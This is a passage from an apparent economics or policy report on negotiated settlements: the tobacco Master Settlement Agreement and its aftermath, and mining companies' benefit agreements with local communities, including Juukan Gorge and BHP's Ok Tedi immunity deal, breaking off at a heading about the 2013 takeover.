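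The companies turned against the bill in the spring and bought television advertisements that called it a huge tax increase. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 required, and the bill died. In the economists' three-stage game, campaigners add to whatever the firms have volunteered, as the antismoking groups did here. Once the companies had said they could accept 62 cents and FDA control, those terms became the minimum. The groups then demanded more, to the point where the companies preferred to fight, and got no federal law for another eleven years.

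In August 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA had no power to regulate cigarettes, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2000. The 1998 ruling removed one of the companies' main fears without any concession from them.

### The settlement of November 1998

The companies had settled with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota but still faced most of the state suits. On 23 November 1998 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The states released the companies from past claims and from future claims for the cost of treating smokers, and the companies agreed to pay the states every year for as long as they sell cigarettes. Officials valued the payments at $206 billion over the first 25 years.

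The 1998 settlement gave the companies much less protection than they had wanted in 1997. It did not release them from suits by smokers, class actions or suits by the federal government. In July 2000 a Florida jury awarded $145 billion to a class of smokers. The state's supreme court threw out the award in 2006 but let members of the class rely on many of the jury's findings in their own lawsuits, and thousands sued.

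The 1998 settlement relied on its payment rules and on laws passed by each state instead of an act of Congress. Together, these imposed on competitors much of what the companies had asked Congress to impose.

The annual payment falls almost in proportion when cigarette shipments fall, and it rises by at least 3% a year for inflation. Each company pays according to its market share. The payments therefore work like the 62-cent charge, unlike the fixed totals in McCain's bill. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the signing. Bulow and Klemperer thought the new agreement was as bad as the separate state settlements, which they regarded as price-fixing that benefited whichever government had sued.

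A company outside the agreement could have undercut that price, so every state passed an escrow law. These laws require a manufacturer that has not signed to deposit roughly what the signers pay for each cigarette. From 2007 the deposit was about 38 cents a pack before adjusting for inflation. The manufacturer keeps the interest and gets the deposit back after 25 years unless the state has won a claim against it. In 1998 small companies were selling discount cigarettes at about 34 cents a pack wholesale, so a deposit of that size could double the price they needed to charge. The states said that without these laws, a small company might make money for years and vanish before any smoker fell ill.

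Smaller companies could also join, and those that did so within 90 days received a lasting exemption from payments on sales up to their 1998 market share or 125% of their 1997 share, whichever is larger. Liggett had 1.3% of the market in 1997, so its exemption covered about 1.6% of a 24-billion-pack market, or 390 million packs. If the charge is 40 cents a pack, the exemption is worth about $156 million a year. A company that joins later, or that did not exist in 1998, pays on every pack. According to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces $33.7 Million Payment from Ongoing Settlement* (2026), about 41 more companies have joined the original four.

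The agreement also gives the states a financial reason to enforce the escrow laws. If companies outside the agreement gain too much of the market, the signers can reduce their payments to the states. *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023), published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), which helps the states administer the agreement, puts non-signers' share of 2022 cigarette sales at 9.8%. The formula subtracts about 2.4 points, to allow for their 1997 share and some growth, and triples the rest. Signers could therefore cut their payments by 22%, or $1.55 billion.

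A state avoids the cut in its payments if it shows that it "diligently enforced" its escrow law, but its share of the cut then moves to states that did not. Suppose ten states each expect $100 million and the cut is 20%, or $200 million in total. If nine prove that they enforced the law, the tenth could lose its entire $100 million. Each state therefore has a strong reason to police its cigarette market, which benefits the companies it sued.

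Bulow and Klemperer had wondered whether such an arrangement would be legal without an act of Congress. Importers and small manufacturers sued, arguing that the states were enforcing a cartel, but federal appeals courts sided with the states.

### The states' stake in the companies

By 21 April 2026 the states in the agreement had received $176.4 billion, according to NAAG's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21, 2026* (2026). Yearly payments peaked at $7.65 billion in 2009 and were $6.26 billion in 2025. The 2026 total was $5.07 billion as of that date. The states have collected less in 27 years than officials projected for the first 25, mainly because people stopped smoking faster than expected.

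Some states sold the right to future settlement payments to a special authority, which issued bonds backed by them. Ohio raised more than $5 billion this way in 2007, largely to build schools. The state gets cash at once, and investors usually have no claim on the state beyond the settlement money, so they bear the loss if smoking falls too quickly. In December 2025 Ohio's authority had to take $24.9 million from its reserves to meet an $81.6 million interest payment, according to Octus' *Smoke Signals From Buckeye Tobacco April Payment Underscore Sectorwide Scarcity* (2026). That left the reserves $28.2 million below the level the bonds require. In January 2026 some of the authority's long-dated bonds were trading at less than 8 cents for each dollar due at maturity.

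The Colorado General Assembly's *2026 Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement Forecast* also predicts that the state's receipts will fall, from the $77.0 million received in 2025 to $72.3 million in 2026 and $68.5 million in 2027.

Appeal bonds provide the most direct evidence that the payments changed how states behave. A company that loses a lawsuit normally has to post a bond for the full judgment before it can appeal, to ensure that the winner is paid. In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes and set the bond at $12 billion. The company warned that it might have to file for bankruptcy and miss its April payment of about $2.6 billion to the states. More than 30 attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond, although many of their offices had sued Philip Morris a few years earlier. The judge reduced it,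 and the company paid the states on time. The Illinois Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005.

Just before the 2000 verdict, Florida capped appeal bonds for punitive damages in class actions at $100 million. Most states now limit appeal bonds, and some wrote their limits specifically for companies in the settlement. Smokers could still sue under these laws, but those who won could no longer threaten a company with immediate bankruptcy. In 1997 the companies had asked Congress for protection from ruinous judgments, and they later got much of it from state legislatures that needed their money.

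States raised cigarette taxes even though they depended on the settlement payments. The average state tax rose from 32 cents a pack in 1997 to almost $2 by the mid-2020s. The rules for dividing the money help explain why. Each state receives a fixed percentage of a national total, regardless of how much its own residents smoke. If a state with a 2% share raises its tax and cuts smoking, it loses only 2 cents for every dollar the national payment falls, and it keeps all of its own tax revenue. But when a company is about to go bankrupt, every state stands to lose its share of that company's payments at the same time.

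States spend little of the money on helping people quit. In fiscal year 2026 they will collect an estimated $7 billion in settlement money and $14.7 billion in tobacco taxes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. They will spend $728.6 million on preventing tobacco use, less than a quarter of the $3.3 billion that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. The agreement left the states free to use the money as they liked, and the attorneys general who signed it could not bind future legislatures to a health budget.

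### Advertising, documents and smoking

The public did gain from the agreement. The companies may no longer use cartoons, put brand names on clothing, or pay to place cigarettes in films, according to NAAG's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. They stopped advertising on billboards, shut down their main lobbying and research bodies, and paid to set up the organisation now known as the Truth Initiative, which campaigns against youth smoking.

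These limits may have cost the companies little. Bulow and Klemperer calculated that future smokers accounted for at most a sixth of the industry's long-run profits, and that the companies would spend much of that money competing for them. A ban on advertising to young people saves each company the cost of matching the others. The 1997 negotiations lasted two and a half months, but the companies agreed to drop Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man after the first day. The 1998 agreement banned cartoon characters but not human ones, so Philip Morris could still use its cowboy in magazines. The companies also moved their spending to marketing that the limits did not cover. Their total marketing spending rose from $5.1 billion in 1996 to about $15 billion in 2003, most of it on discounts that offset part of the price increase.

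The companies had more reason to regret opening their files, which researchers and lawyers have used ever since. The settlement did not release the companies from federal claims, and the Justice Department sued them for racketeering in 1999. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, and they later had to publish corrections in newspapers and on television. A company that makes an offer to end litigation may therefore give other claimants the evidence they need.

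The share of adults who smoke fell from 23.3% in 2000 to 10.8% in 2023, according to the American Lung Association (2026). Cigarette sales were already falling by about 1.8% a year between 1981 and 1997, before the settlement, and fell by about 3.8% a year from 1999 to 2025. The 45-cent price increase must have contributed, since at an elasticity of −0.4 it would cut sales by about 9%. But state and federal taxes, bans on smoking indoors and, more recently, e-cigarettes also reduced sales, and nobody can say how much of the decline would have happened without the settlement. The companies owe the states nothing for e-cigarettes, and Octus cites federal survey data in which the number of adults who only use e-cigarettes rose by about 7.2 million between 2017 and 2023, while the number who only smoke cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million.

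### Competitors and unpaid money

If the agreement was meant to protect the original signers from competition, it has only partly worked. Their share of cigarettes sold fell from 93% in 1999 (409 billion of 442 billion) to 69% in 2025 (110 billion of 160 billion), according to NAAG's *MSAI Shipments and Total Market 1999-2025* (2026). Smaller companies that joined later, including those with exempt shares, increased their market share from 2.5% in 1999 to 13.8% in 2022.

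Companies outside the agreement grew quickly at first because of a loophole in the escrow laws. A manufacturer could reclaim any deposit above what the state would have received if the manufacturer had joined. A company that sold all its cigarettes in a state entitled to 2% of the national payment could therefore get back about 98% of its deposit. Non-signers' market share rose to 8.4% in 2003. After the states closed the loophole, it fell to 5.7% in 2007, which suggests that the escrow laws hold back competitors when they work. It then rose to 10.2% in 2021, perhaps because higher prices made cheap brands more attractive.

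Even so, the original signers kept more than two-thirds of a very profitable market while paying the states billions of dollars a year. Competition among them also shrank when R.J. Reynolds took over Brown & Williamson in 2004 and Lorillard in 2015.

The growth of non-signers gives the companies a reason to dispute their payments every year. The maximum possible cut to payments for 2024 sales was $1.69 billion, according to NAAG's *OPM and SPM Maximum Potential NPM Adjustments* (2025). The companies often withhold part of the contested amount or pay it into a separate account until arbitrators decide which states enforced their laws. In 2013 arbitrators found that six states, including Pennsylvania and Missouri, had not enforced their laws well enough in 2003. Payments to those states fell sharply the next year, although state courts later restored some of the money.

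These cases move slowly, and Ohio did not win a ruling that it had properly enforced its law in 2005, 2006 and 2007 until March 2025. Iowa sued Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds in 2022 in a dispute over $133 million and settled in 2023 for more than $171 million, spread over six years. The Seattle Medium reported that Washington State obtained more than $277 million from R.J. Reynolds and other companies and about $66 million from Philip Morris. The state's total receipts rose from $94 million in 2024 to $363 million in 2025.

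The companies can therefore withhold money they may owe for up to two decades, and a state with a budget to balance has a reason to accept less. The contract looked permanent in 1998, but the parties are still negotiating, with the companies first deciding how much to pay and then disputing the amount.

### Philip Morris and the law of 2009

After the Supreme Court's ruling in 2000, only Congress could give the FDA power over cigarettes. Philip Morris began to support a bill to do so, and its lobbyists worked with some of the antismoking groups that had opposed the industry in 1998. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the bill, and critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. President Obama signed it as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009, twelve years after the companies announced their own plan.

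The law lets the FDA set standards for the contents of cigarettes, but not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. The law itself bans fruit and sweet flavours, but not menthol, and prohibits misleading words such as "light". Manufacturers pay for the FDA's work through fees based on market share. New products must go through FDA review before sale, while those already on sale in February 2007 may stay on the market.

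Philip Morris stood to gain from regulation because it had about half the market and the best-known brand. Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win customers from Marlboro, and a review of new products is a heavier burden for a company without a large scientific staff. Raising rivals' costs would explain Philip Morris's support, and the opposition from R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fits that explanation. But Philip Morris may also have wanted to look respectable to jurors, or expected a law sooner or later and preferred to help write it. The antismoking groups knew its motives and supported the law anyway, because they thought regulation that also suited Philip Morris was better than none.

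The FDA has used its strongest powers cautiously. It proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Earlier that month, in the last days of the Biden administration, the agency had proposed cutting the nicotine in cigarettes to a level too low to keep people addicted.

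## Mining companies' agreements with local communities

The tobacco companies bargained with state governments that had lawyers, statistics and the power to pass helpful laws. People who live near a proposed mine usually have much less, and many learn of the project only after their government has decided it wants the mine. Mining companies still sign contracts with them that offer money, jobs and some influence over the site in return for consent, or at least silence. These contracts became normal practice in Canada and Australia after the 1990s, and several African countries now require them.

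### What the agreements contain

In Canada, mining companies sign impact and benefit agreements with one or more Indigenous governments near the site. The community typically receives fixed payments, a share of production or profits, preference for jobs and training, and an early chance to bid for supply contracts. A joint committee may monitor the mine's effects on water and wildlife. In return, the community supports the project or promises not to oppose it before regulators and courts.

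Native title agreements in Australia have similar terms, but they also help to make the mine legal. Native title is the right to land that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples hold under their own laws and customs, which the High Court first recognised in the Mabo case of 1992. A government's grant of a mining lease over such land is a "future act", which is valid only if it meets the requirements of the Native Title Act 1993. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Fulfilling the Promise of Mabo* (2026) lists several ways to meet them, including an Indigenous land use agreement, which can validate any kind of future act if all the parties consent.

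Fortescue, an iron-ore company, told the parliamentary inquiry whose final report was *A Way Forward* (Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia, 2021) that it offered compensation, training and business contracts in return for "the temporary suppression of Native Title rights during mining". It said it had awarded more than A$2.5 billion of work to Aboriginal businesses and joint ventures since 2011.

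Elsewhere, especially in Africa, these agreements are usually called community development agreements. Residents seldom own a right that the company must buy, so the money often goes to a foundation that pays for schools, clinics and scholarships. The parties also agree on how to settle complaints, which the company hopes will keep people from blocking the road.

A community paid for each tonne or ounce produced receives money even in years when the mine loses money. A share of profits is worth more in a boom, but it depends on the company's accounts. A mine's parent company can charge the mine for management or loans, as the parents of electric utilities did in the 1920s, and each charge reduces the profit shared with the community.

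### Consultation, negotiation and the blockade

Canada's constitution has protected Aboriginal and treaty rights since 1982. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled in the Haida Nation case that governments must consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could harm rights they claim, even if no court has confirmed those rights. The duty falls on the government, not the company, and does not give Indigenous peoples a veto. But a court can cancel a permit if the consultation was poor, so a company has good reason to sign an agreement with the affected community before seeking a permit.

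In Australia, native title holders have a right to negotiate over most mining leases. The parties must negotiate in good faith for at least six months, after which either side can ask the National Native Title Tribunal to decide. The tribunal may allow the lease, allow it with conditions or refuse it, but it cannot legally award payments based on the mine's profits or output. In its early years it attached conditions in only seven cases, and most of the conditions were procedural. The Kimberley Land Council, which represents Aboriginal people in the north of Western Australia, told an inquiry that a company without an agreement still had "an almost 100% chance" of getting its lease.

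A company could be willing to pay much more for an agreement if the community had the power to refuse the mine. Suppose a mine is worth $500 million to its owner if it starts on time. Going to the tribunal would delay it by a year, at a cost of $40 million, and the tribunal refuses one application in fifty. Without an agreement, the owner can expect about $451 million, so it would pay at most $49 million for one. The community might accept far less, because it knows it may get no share of the output if it holds out. If the community could refuse the mine outright, the most the owner would pay would rise to $500 million. Traditional owners of Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory are closer to having that power, because a 1976 law lets them refuse exploration.

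In Ghana the state owns the minerals and grants the leases. Farmers can claim compensation for land use and lost crops, but beyond that their influence comes mostly from protests and blockades, or from the company's fear of them. A company may also follow its own policy of seeking consent. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, an Australian political scientist who has studied and advised on negotiations between mining companies and communities for decades, writes in *Negotiating Major Project Agreements* that corporate policy gives a community "a much weaker basis" than a law that lets it prohibit or constrain a project.

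### Newmont's payments at Ahafo

Newmont, an American gold company, began commercial production at Ahafo in central Ghana in 2006. The International Finance Corporation, the arm of the World Bank that invests in private companies, expected the mine to pay Ghana over $300 million in taxes and royalties (IFC 2006). In 2008 Newmont and the surrounding communities signed agreements on their general relationship, local employment and a development foundation. Newmont says it funds the foundation with $1 for every ounce of gold sold and 1% of the mine's net profit.

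Newmont's description of the foundation doesn't include the total it has paid. The fixed part must be small, because the mine has produced roughly 330,000 to 800,000 ounces a year. The rest depends on the gold price. The table assumes that the mine sells 600,000 ounces a year and that each costs $1,200 to produce, including taxes. For comparison, the last column shows a payment of 1% of sales, the minimum that Kenya has since set for its own mines.

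| Gold price per ounce | Sales | Net profit | Payment under the Ahafo formula | Payment of 1% of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $720 million | $0 | $0.6 million | $7.2 million |
| $1,500 | $900 million | $180 million | $2.4 million | $9.0 million |
| $3,000 | $1,800 million | $1,080 million | $11.4 million | $18.0 million |

The foundation gets almost nothing in a bad year, and the company keeps about 99% of the profit in a good one. A royalty of 5% of sales, the standard rate in Ghana's mining law from 2010, would bring the government $45 million in the middle case. Newmont's *2024 Taxes and Royalties Contribution Report* shows a similar gap worldwide, with $69 million in community investment and $1.9 billion in payments to governments.

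Even a small payment can make financial sense for the company. In the middle case, a blockade that stopped the mine for a week would cost it about $3.5 million in profit, more than the foundation receives in a year, although the company could still mine and sell that gold later. Newmont has studied this trade-off. The Wharton School's *Calculating the Net Present Value of Sustainability Initiatives at Newmont's Ahafo Mine* (2023) is a teaching case on how to put a financial value on the company's social programmes. It quotes one of the mine's planners, who thought that without figures "you don't have good analysis".

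Newmont made a similar promise at Akyem, its other Ghanaian mine. Class FM's *Newmont Akyem signs social responsibility agreements with host communities* reported a payment of $1 an ounce and 1% of profit before tax. Newmont has since sold Akyem to Zijin, a Chinese firm, for about $770 million after tax (Newmont, 2025). Mines often change hands, so a community needs terms that also bind the next owner.

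### Bargaining power and the quality of terms

Most of these contracts are confidential, which makes them hard to compare. O'Faircheallaigh obtained access to dozens and scored their terms. *Indigenous Participation in Environmental Management of Mining Projects*, which he wrote with Tony Corbett in 2005, uses a scale from −1 to 6. An agreement scored −1 if the community gave up existing environmental rights, and 1 if the company only promised to obey the law. Joint decisions scored 5, and letting the community act alone against environmental damage scored 6. Most of the agreements did not increase Aboriginal participation, which O'Faircheallaigh and Corbett attributed to weak negotiating positions.

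In *Negotiating Cultural Heritage?*, O'Faircheallaigh examined 41 agreements and concluded that they could protect heritage, but only where the community's weak bargaining position had been corrected. His book *Negotiations in the Indigenous World* (2016) extends the comparison to 45 negotiations across Australia's main mining regions, with four detailed cases from Australia and Canada. Agreements differ partly because of the law, and partly because of communities' ability to pay for their own lawyers and experts and to stay united through years of talks.

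This is the best comparative evidence available, and it fits the bargaining models, in which a firm improves its offer when its alternative to a deal gets worse. But the studies cannot fully separate bargaining power from other advantages, such as a richer deposit. They also measure what the parties wrote down rather than what the agreements achieved, and O'Faircheallaigh himself complained in *Native Title and Agreement Making in the Mining Industry* that Australians had paid little systematic attention to those results.

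In *Impact and Benefit Agreements: Are They Working?*, Prno (2010) studied how people in Yellowknife, Dettah and Kugluktuk, in Canada's far north, judged their agreements with mining companies. Opinions varied between communities, but the agreements were generally meeting their objectives, especially in delivering benefits. Prno considered this a marked change from the past, when northern mines had left local people with little. However, modest objectives are easier to meet, and Prno wanted longer studies that also looked beyond the agreements' objectives.

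### Why both sides sign, and what silence costs

The Chamber of Minerals and Energy, which represents the industry in Western Australia, told the inquiry that investors need stable access to land for the life of a mine. A private contract can give companies that certainty sooner than a contested permit can. Keeping the terms confidential also stops the next community from demanding the same price.

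Communities have their own reasons to sign these agreements. Under a contract, they receive money directly instead of through the treasury, and they can enforce the terms without relying on a minister's support. Where the law protects them poorly, a contract may be the best protection they can get. Sara Slattery of the Robe River Kuruma people in Western Australia said that her people were not against mining, but she also described having to spend mining royalties on protecting heritage from mining companies.

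The main criticism is that a community sells its voice in public decisions along with its consent. *Powerful or Just Plain Power-Full?* (Caine and Krogman, 2010) analysed Canadian agreements using the sociologist Steven Lukes's account of power, which includes winning an open dispute, keeping an issue off the agenda, and shaping what people want. A company that offers a higher royalty may be conceding something in the open dispute, but its contract can still keep issues off the agenda. If the contract is secret, a community cannot learn what its neighbours obtained, and if it bars objections, the community cannot raise harms that become clear only later. Caine and Krogman also feared that people busy negotiating the terms of one mine would stop asking what kind of development they wanted, and how fast.

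Private agreements also deprive governments of information. In Canada, a mine usually goes through a public environmental assessment, in which officials weigh its benefits against its harms. Klein points out in *EIA and IBAs* that the private agreement is not part of the evidence, so the assessors do not know what the community will receive. In *The rules of engagement?*, Lukas-Amulung and Bradshaw (2009) found that the two processes ran in parallel in the Northwest Territories with no formal connection. If the people who know the land best have promised not to object, officials may take their silence for approval.

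In the three-stage game, firms offer enough that a campaign isn't worth running. A no-objection clause goes further by making the campaign a breach of contract. This protects the company, which pays once, against neighbours who take the money and then fight the mine anyway. But the community gives up its right to object before it knows what the company will want to do in ten or twenty years.

### Juukan Gorge

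Such a clause harmed the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura peoples (PKKP) in the Pilbara, Western Australia's iron-ore region. On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto set off a blast that wrecked two rock shelters on their land in Juukan Gorge. One held evidence of human occupation going back 46,000 years.

The destruction was legal because a minister had approved it in 2013 under section 18 of the state's Aboriginal Heritage Act 1972. Traditional owners could not appeal, and nobody could reverse the decision when evidence of the site's importance grew. Rio Tinto had considered four designs for the mine and chose the only one that required destroying the shelters, because it gave access to the most ore. The first report on the case, the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia's *Never Again* (2020), found no evidence that the company had shown the PKKP the other three designs.

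The PKKP had signed their main agreement with Rio Tinto in March 2011. It was 740 pages long, and they had to take in a 330-page regional deed during the same negotiations. The terms barred them from objecting to the company's projects, and from asking the federal government for emergency protection without giving Rio Tinto 30 business days' notice and getting its consent. Donna Meyer, a PKKP director, testified that the regional body that represented them had warned them not even to raise the matter with the company.

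On 15 May 2020 Rio Tinto staff told the PKKP's heritage manager that the blast was two days away. The company then postponed it several times. On 19 May the PKKP instructed their lawyers to seek a federal declaration, and the next day a lawyer called the environment minister's office, which did not call back. Rio Tinto's lawyers replied that the agreement did not allow an application. The agreement's notice period was thirty business days, or six weeks, and the explosives were already in the ground.

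The PKKP faced other obstacles besides the clause. Their lawyer testified that the PKKP held back the application because of safety advice about removing the charges, and the committee faulted him for not knowing how to apply. Rio Tinto removed some charges to protect three other sites that it had no permission to damage, but the PKKP thought it was trying to save the shelters.

The committee concluded that mining companies in the region offered agreements on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and that communities that refused lost the royalties, jobs and contracts. It blamed weak state and federal laws for giving Rio Tinto too much power, and the company's internal changes for making the destruction of the Juukan Gorge caves almost inevitable. Its final report described the affair as "at best, corporate incompetence or, at worst, deliberate corporate misdirection". The Australasian Centre for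 Corporate Responsibility, which lobbies companies through their shareholders, called for an end to the industry's "virtual self-regulation" of heritage in its statement *Juukan Gorge caves inquiry*.

### What changed after 2020

Companies acted before Parliament did. Rio Tinto's chief executive and two other senior executives resigned, with payments that Monash Lens' *Moral lessons unlearned* puts at $40 million. The company began rewriting its agreements across the Pilbara. BHP, another large miner, released traditional owners from its gag clauses, and the industry's national association said companies should not use them. The committee welcomed this but noted that the public had little information about which agreements had changed or how.

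The PKKP and Rio Tinto signed a new agreement in May 2025 that Rio Tinto (2025) said would bring the PKKP into the design of mines on their land. Terry Drage, who chairs the PKKP's corporation, said his people would gain certainty that their important places were safe from mining, and the company would know much earlier where it could dig. Rio Tinto has continued to sign such deals, including an interim one with the Ngarlawangga people that was reported in September (Arnoldi, 2026, *Rio Tinto signs new interim agreement with native group around West Angelas*).

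The law has changed more slowly. Western Australia brought in a new heritage act in July 2023, but scrapped it within months after complaints from farmers and other landowners, and restored the 1972 act with amendments. Traditional owners can now seek a review of section 18 decisions. The federal government accepted seven of the committee's eight final recommendations, wholly or in principle, according to Mondaq's *Commonwealth Government's response to the Juukan Gorge inquiry released today*. The federal government also asked the Law Reform Commission to review the rules on future acts.

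The commission's report, which reached Parliament on 24 June 2026, makes 86 recommendations, including stronger standards of good faith and a tribunal that can help the parties negotiate and carry out agreements. The changes would also let native title holders ask for an early ruling on whether a project may go ahead. Zillmann, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *An overhaul of the future act regime may be on the way*, written for the law firm Allens, expect the changes to amount to a "wholesale rewrite" if Parliament adopts them. Until it does, the protection that traditional owners have gained since 2020 depends heavily on contracts that the companies chose to improve. By voluntarily giving up the gag clauses, the companies removed the grievance that was easiest to explain to voters, though nobody knows whether that slowed the legislation.

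### From voluntary practice to legal duty

In Canada, benefit agreements became compulsory in stages. In 1996 the federal government expected "satisfactory progress" within sixty days on agreements with Indigenous communities before it would let the Ekati diamond mine proceed. It took no part in the talks and issued no rules for them. Modern land-claim treaties go further. Under the Nunavut Agreement of 1993, a major project on Inuit land cannot start until the company and the Inuit have settled a benefit agreement, through an arbitrator if necessary. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that such agreements are "common business practice" in mining, whereas legislation requires them for oil and gas.

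African governments have more often set a minimum payment. Nigeria made community development agreements compulsory in 2007. Guinea's 2011 mining code requires companies to contribute 0.5% of their turnover for iron ore and bauxite, and 1% for other minerals. Kenya passed a similar law in 2016 and set its 1% minimum the next year, and the Democratic Republic of Congo adopted a rate of 0.3% in 2018. A minimum helps the communities with the least bargaining power, but it could also become the most that any company offers. The table for Ahafo shows how much more 1% of sales can bring than a voluntary formula.

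Because these laws require a company to pay every community, it cannot easily present the money as a gift and has less reason to demand silence in return. Its competitors face the other costs too, so a miner that already has a generous agreement may welcome the law.

Much more is known about what the laws require than about what companies have paid. Guinea adopted its mining code in 2011 but did not create the fund to receive the contributions until 2017, so communities there had to wait for their government. Payments based on sales are easier to check than payments based on profit. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, a disclosure standard that more than 50 countries follow, requires them to publish significant social payments that companies must make by law or contract.

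A signed contract does not guarantee payment either. The Eastern Guruma people's corporation told the Australian inquiry that Fortescue had withheld A$1.9 million in royalties since February 2020 because the corporation had asked for information about new mining leases before approving them. Fortescue's agreements had no gag clauses, and its chief executive had told the inquiry that its native title partners were free to oppose its plans. The corporation counted at least 434 heritage sites on Guruma land that mining had destroyed.

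## Ok Tedi: a mine's majority stake given up for legal immunity

Newmont and Rio Tinto kept their mines and paid nearby communities, but in 2002 the Australian company BHP gave its 52% stake in Papua New Guinea's Ok Tedi copper and gold mine to a new development fund. In return, the country's parliament barred the state from suing BHP over the mine's pollution. In 2013 parliament ended that immunity and took the fund's shares.

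### A mine that BHP wanted to close

The mine opened in 1984 in the mountains of Western Province. An earthquake had wrecked its half-built waste dam, so the mine put its waste into the Ok Tedi, a river that feeds the Fly. *PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (Wylie 2025), a sympathetic history of the fund, reports that the discharge reached about 90 million tonnes a year. The sediment raised the riverbed, and flooding killed forest and damaged villagers' gardens.

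Villagers sued BHP in the Australian state of Victoria in 1994 and settled in 1996. They went back to court in 2000, arguing that the company had broken the settlement. Late that year BHP told the government that it wanted to close the mine early because the damage it caused was hurting the company's finances and reputation. The Singapore High Court's judgment in *Independent State of Papua New Guinea v PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (2019) gives the fullest account of what followed.

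The prime minister, Mekere Morauta, wanted the mine to stay open. It was the government's largest source of revenue, and he remembered how public services had suffered after the Bougainville copper mine closed in the late 1980s. BHP feared lawsuits, but its bargaining position was unusual because the government, afraid that the company would leave, was willing to give up claims against it to keep the mine running.

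The merchant bank Rothschild mediated. Under a non-binding draft from June 2001, BHP would have given up 90% of its stake, but it eventually gave up all of it. In exchange, the state released BHP from environmental liability, promised not to prosecute it, and agreed to write these protections into law.

### Immunity from the state, and from villagers

Papua New Guinea's National Parliament passed the Mining (Ok Tedi Mine Continuation (Ninth Supplemental) Agreement) Act in December 2001. Burton reported in the newspaper Green Left that members received and approved the bill on the same day. He also reported that, according to a study commissioned by BHP, the mine's waste could kill up to 2,000 square kilometres of forest.

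Section 5 barred the state and all its agencies from suing BHP over environmental damage from the mine, or from supporting anyone else's case. It did not stop villagers from suing. The Act instead relied on "community mine continuation agreements", in which villages accepted compensation and agreed to the mine's future operation. A person who signed for a village or clan bound all its members, including children not yet born, even without their authority. If anyone disputed that the signer represented the village, a certificate from a mining official settled the matter. The Act also exempted these contracts from the country's law on unfair transactions.

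At Ok Tedi, a statute could bind people who had signed nothing and whose representatives had no mandate, whereas the gag clause at Juukan Gorge came from a contract signed by the traditional owners' own corporation. Slater and Gordon, the villagers' Australian lawyers, warned that the agreements would release both BHP and the mining company from liability in the Victorian case, according to a summary from the World Rainforest Movement. That case ended in 2004 without a trial.

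The immunity had powerful opponents. Michael Somare, the country's first prime minister, challenged the Act in the Supreme Court, the campaign network Mines and Communities reported at the time. In September 2002 the governor of Western Province asked the government to remove the immunity (the Post-Courier's *Indemnity unfair for Ok Tedi says MP*). Somare had become prime minister again the month before, but the immunity was still in force when he left office nine years later.

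### How the fund divided the money

The PNG Sustainable Development Program was registered in Singapore on 20 October 2001 and received BHP's shares on 7 February 2002. Its founders wanted to keep it out of the control of any future government that might divert the money. They made it a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders, so that nobody could claim its profits.

BHP appointed three of the fund's seven directors. The central bank, the Auditor General (later the Treasurer) and the Chamber of Commerce appointed one each, and those six chose the seventh, from Singapore. BHP and the state could each veto changes to the Program Rules, which controlled how the fund used its money, and either could go to court to enforce the rules.

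The fund also promised to cover BHP's losses from environmental claims, as the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) noted in the same case. If villagers had won damages from BHP, the fund set up for their benefit could have had to pay.

Dividends first paid for the fund's running costs, its contractual obligations and any capital the mining company called for. Two-thirds of what remained went into a long-term fund for development after the mine closed. The other third was available to spend immediately, but only a third of that was reserved for Western Province, whose rivers carried the mine's waste, and the rest was for the country as a whole. Out of every $90 left after the initial payments, the fund saved $60, spent $20 nationally and spent $10 on Western Province.

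Wylie puts dividends at $1.8 billion by the end of 2012, though his yearly figures add up to about $2.0 billion. By then the fund had spent almost $475 million on 662 projects and $66 million on administration, and it had $1.35 billion in long-term savings.

The negotiators of 2001 had expected the fund to receive far less. By 2006 its savings had already reached about $377 million, the amount forecast for when the mine closed. Because the fund saved two-thirds of its dividends, that forecast implied total dividends of only about $565 million. Copper prices rose steeply after BHP left, so the stake it gave away paid several times what had seemed likely. In 2001 giving up the shares would have looked like a small sacrifice for immunity, since BHP wanted to close the mine anyway.

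The fund paid for rural banking, electricity and community projects, but it also spent $45 million on studies for a huge hydroelectric dam and $40 million on preparations for a port, neither of which it built. Managers noted at a 2009 meeting "a tendency to take on too much and deliver too little".

### A shareholder with a reason to keep mining

The fund depended on the mine for its income, and the Australian economist Ross Garnaut chaired both the fund and the mining company. The fund supported engineering studies for mining beyond 2013. It also negotiated the departure of Inmet, a Canadian shareholder, to clear the way for an extension. Inmet had held 18%, and its departure raised the fund's stake to 63.4%, according to the fund's chief executive in The National's *PNGSDP* (2012).

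As an owner, it could also push for less pollution. It supported a $150 million allocation to reduce environmental damage and a pipeline to carry the most harmful material away from the river. But an owner that wants cleaner mining may still resist closure, which parliament had recognised in 2001 as one way to shorten the damage.

The state already owned 20% of the company before the transfer and had fought to keep the mine open. Wylie reports that the affected communities unanimously approved the extension. The transfer added another party with an interest in continued mining, an organisation with its own board, staff and hundreds of projects that would lose their funding if mining stopped.

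### The takeover of 2013

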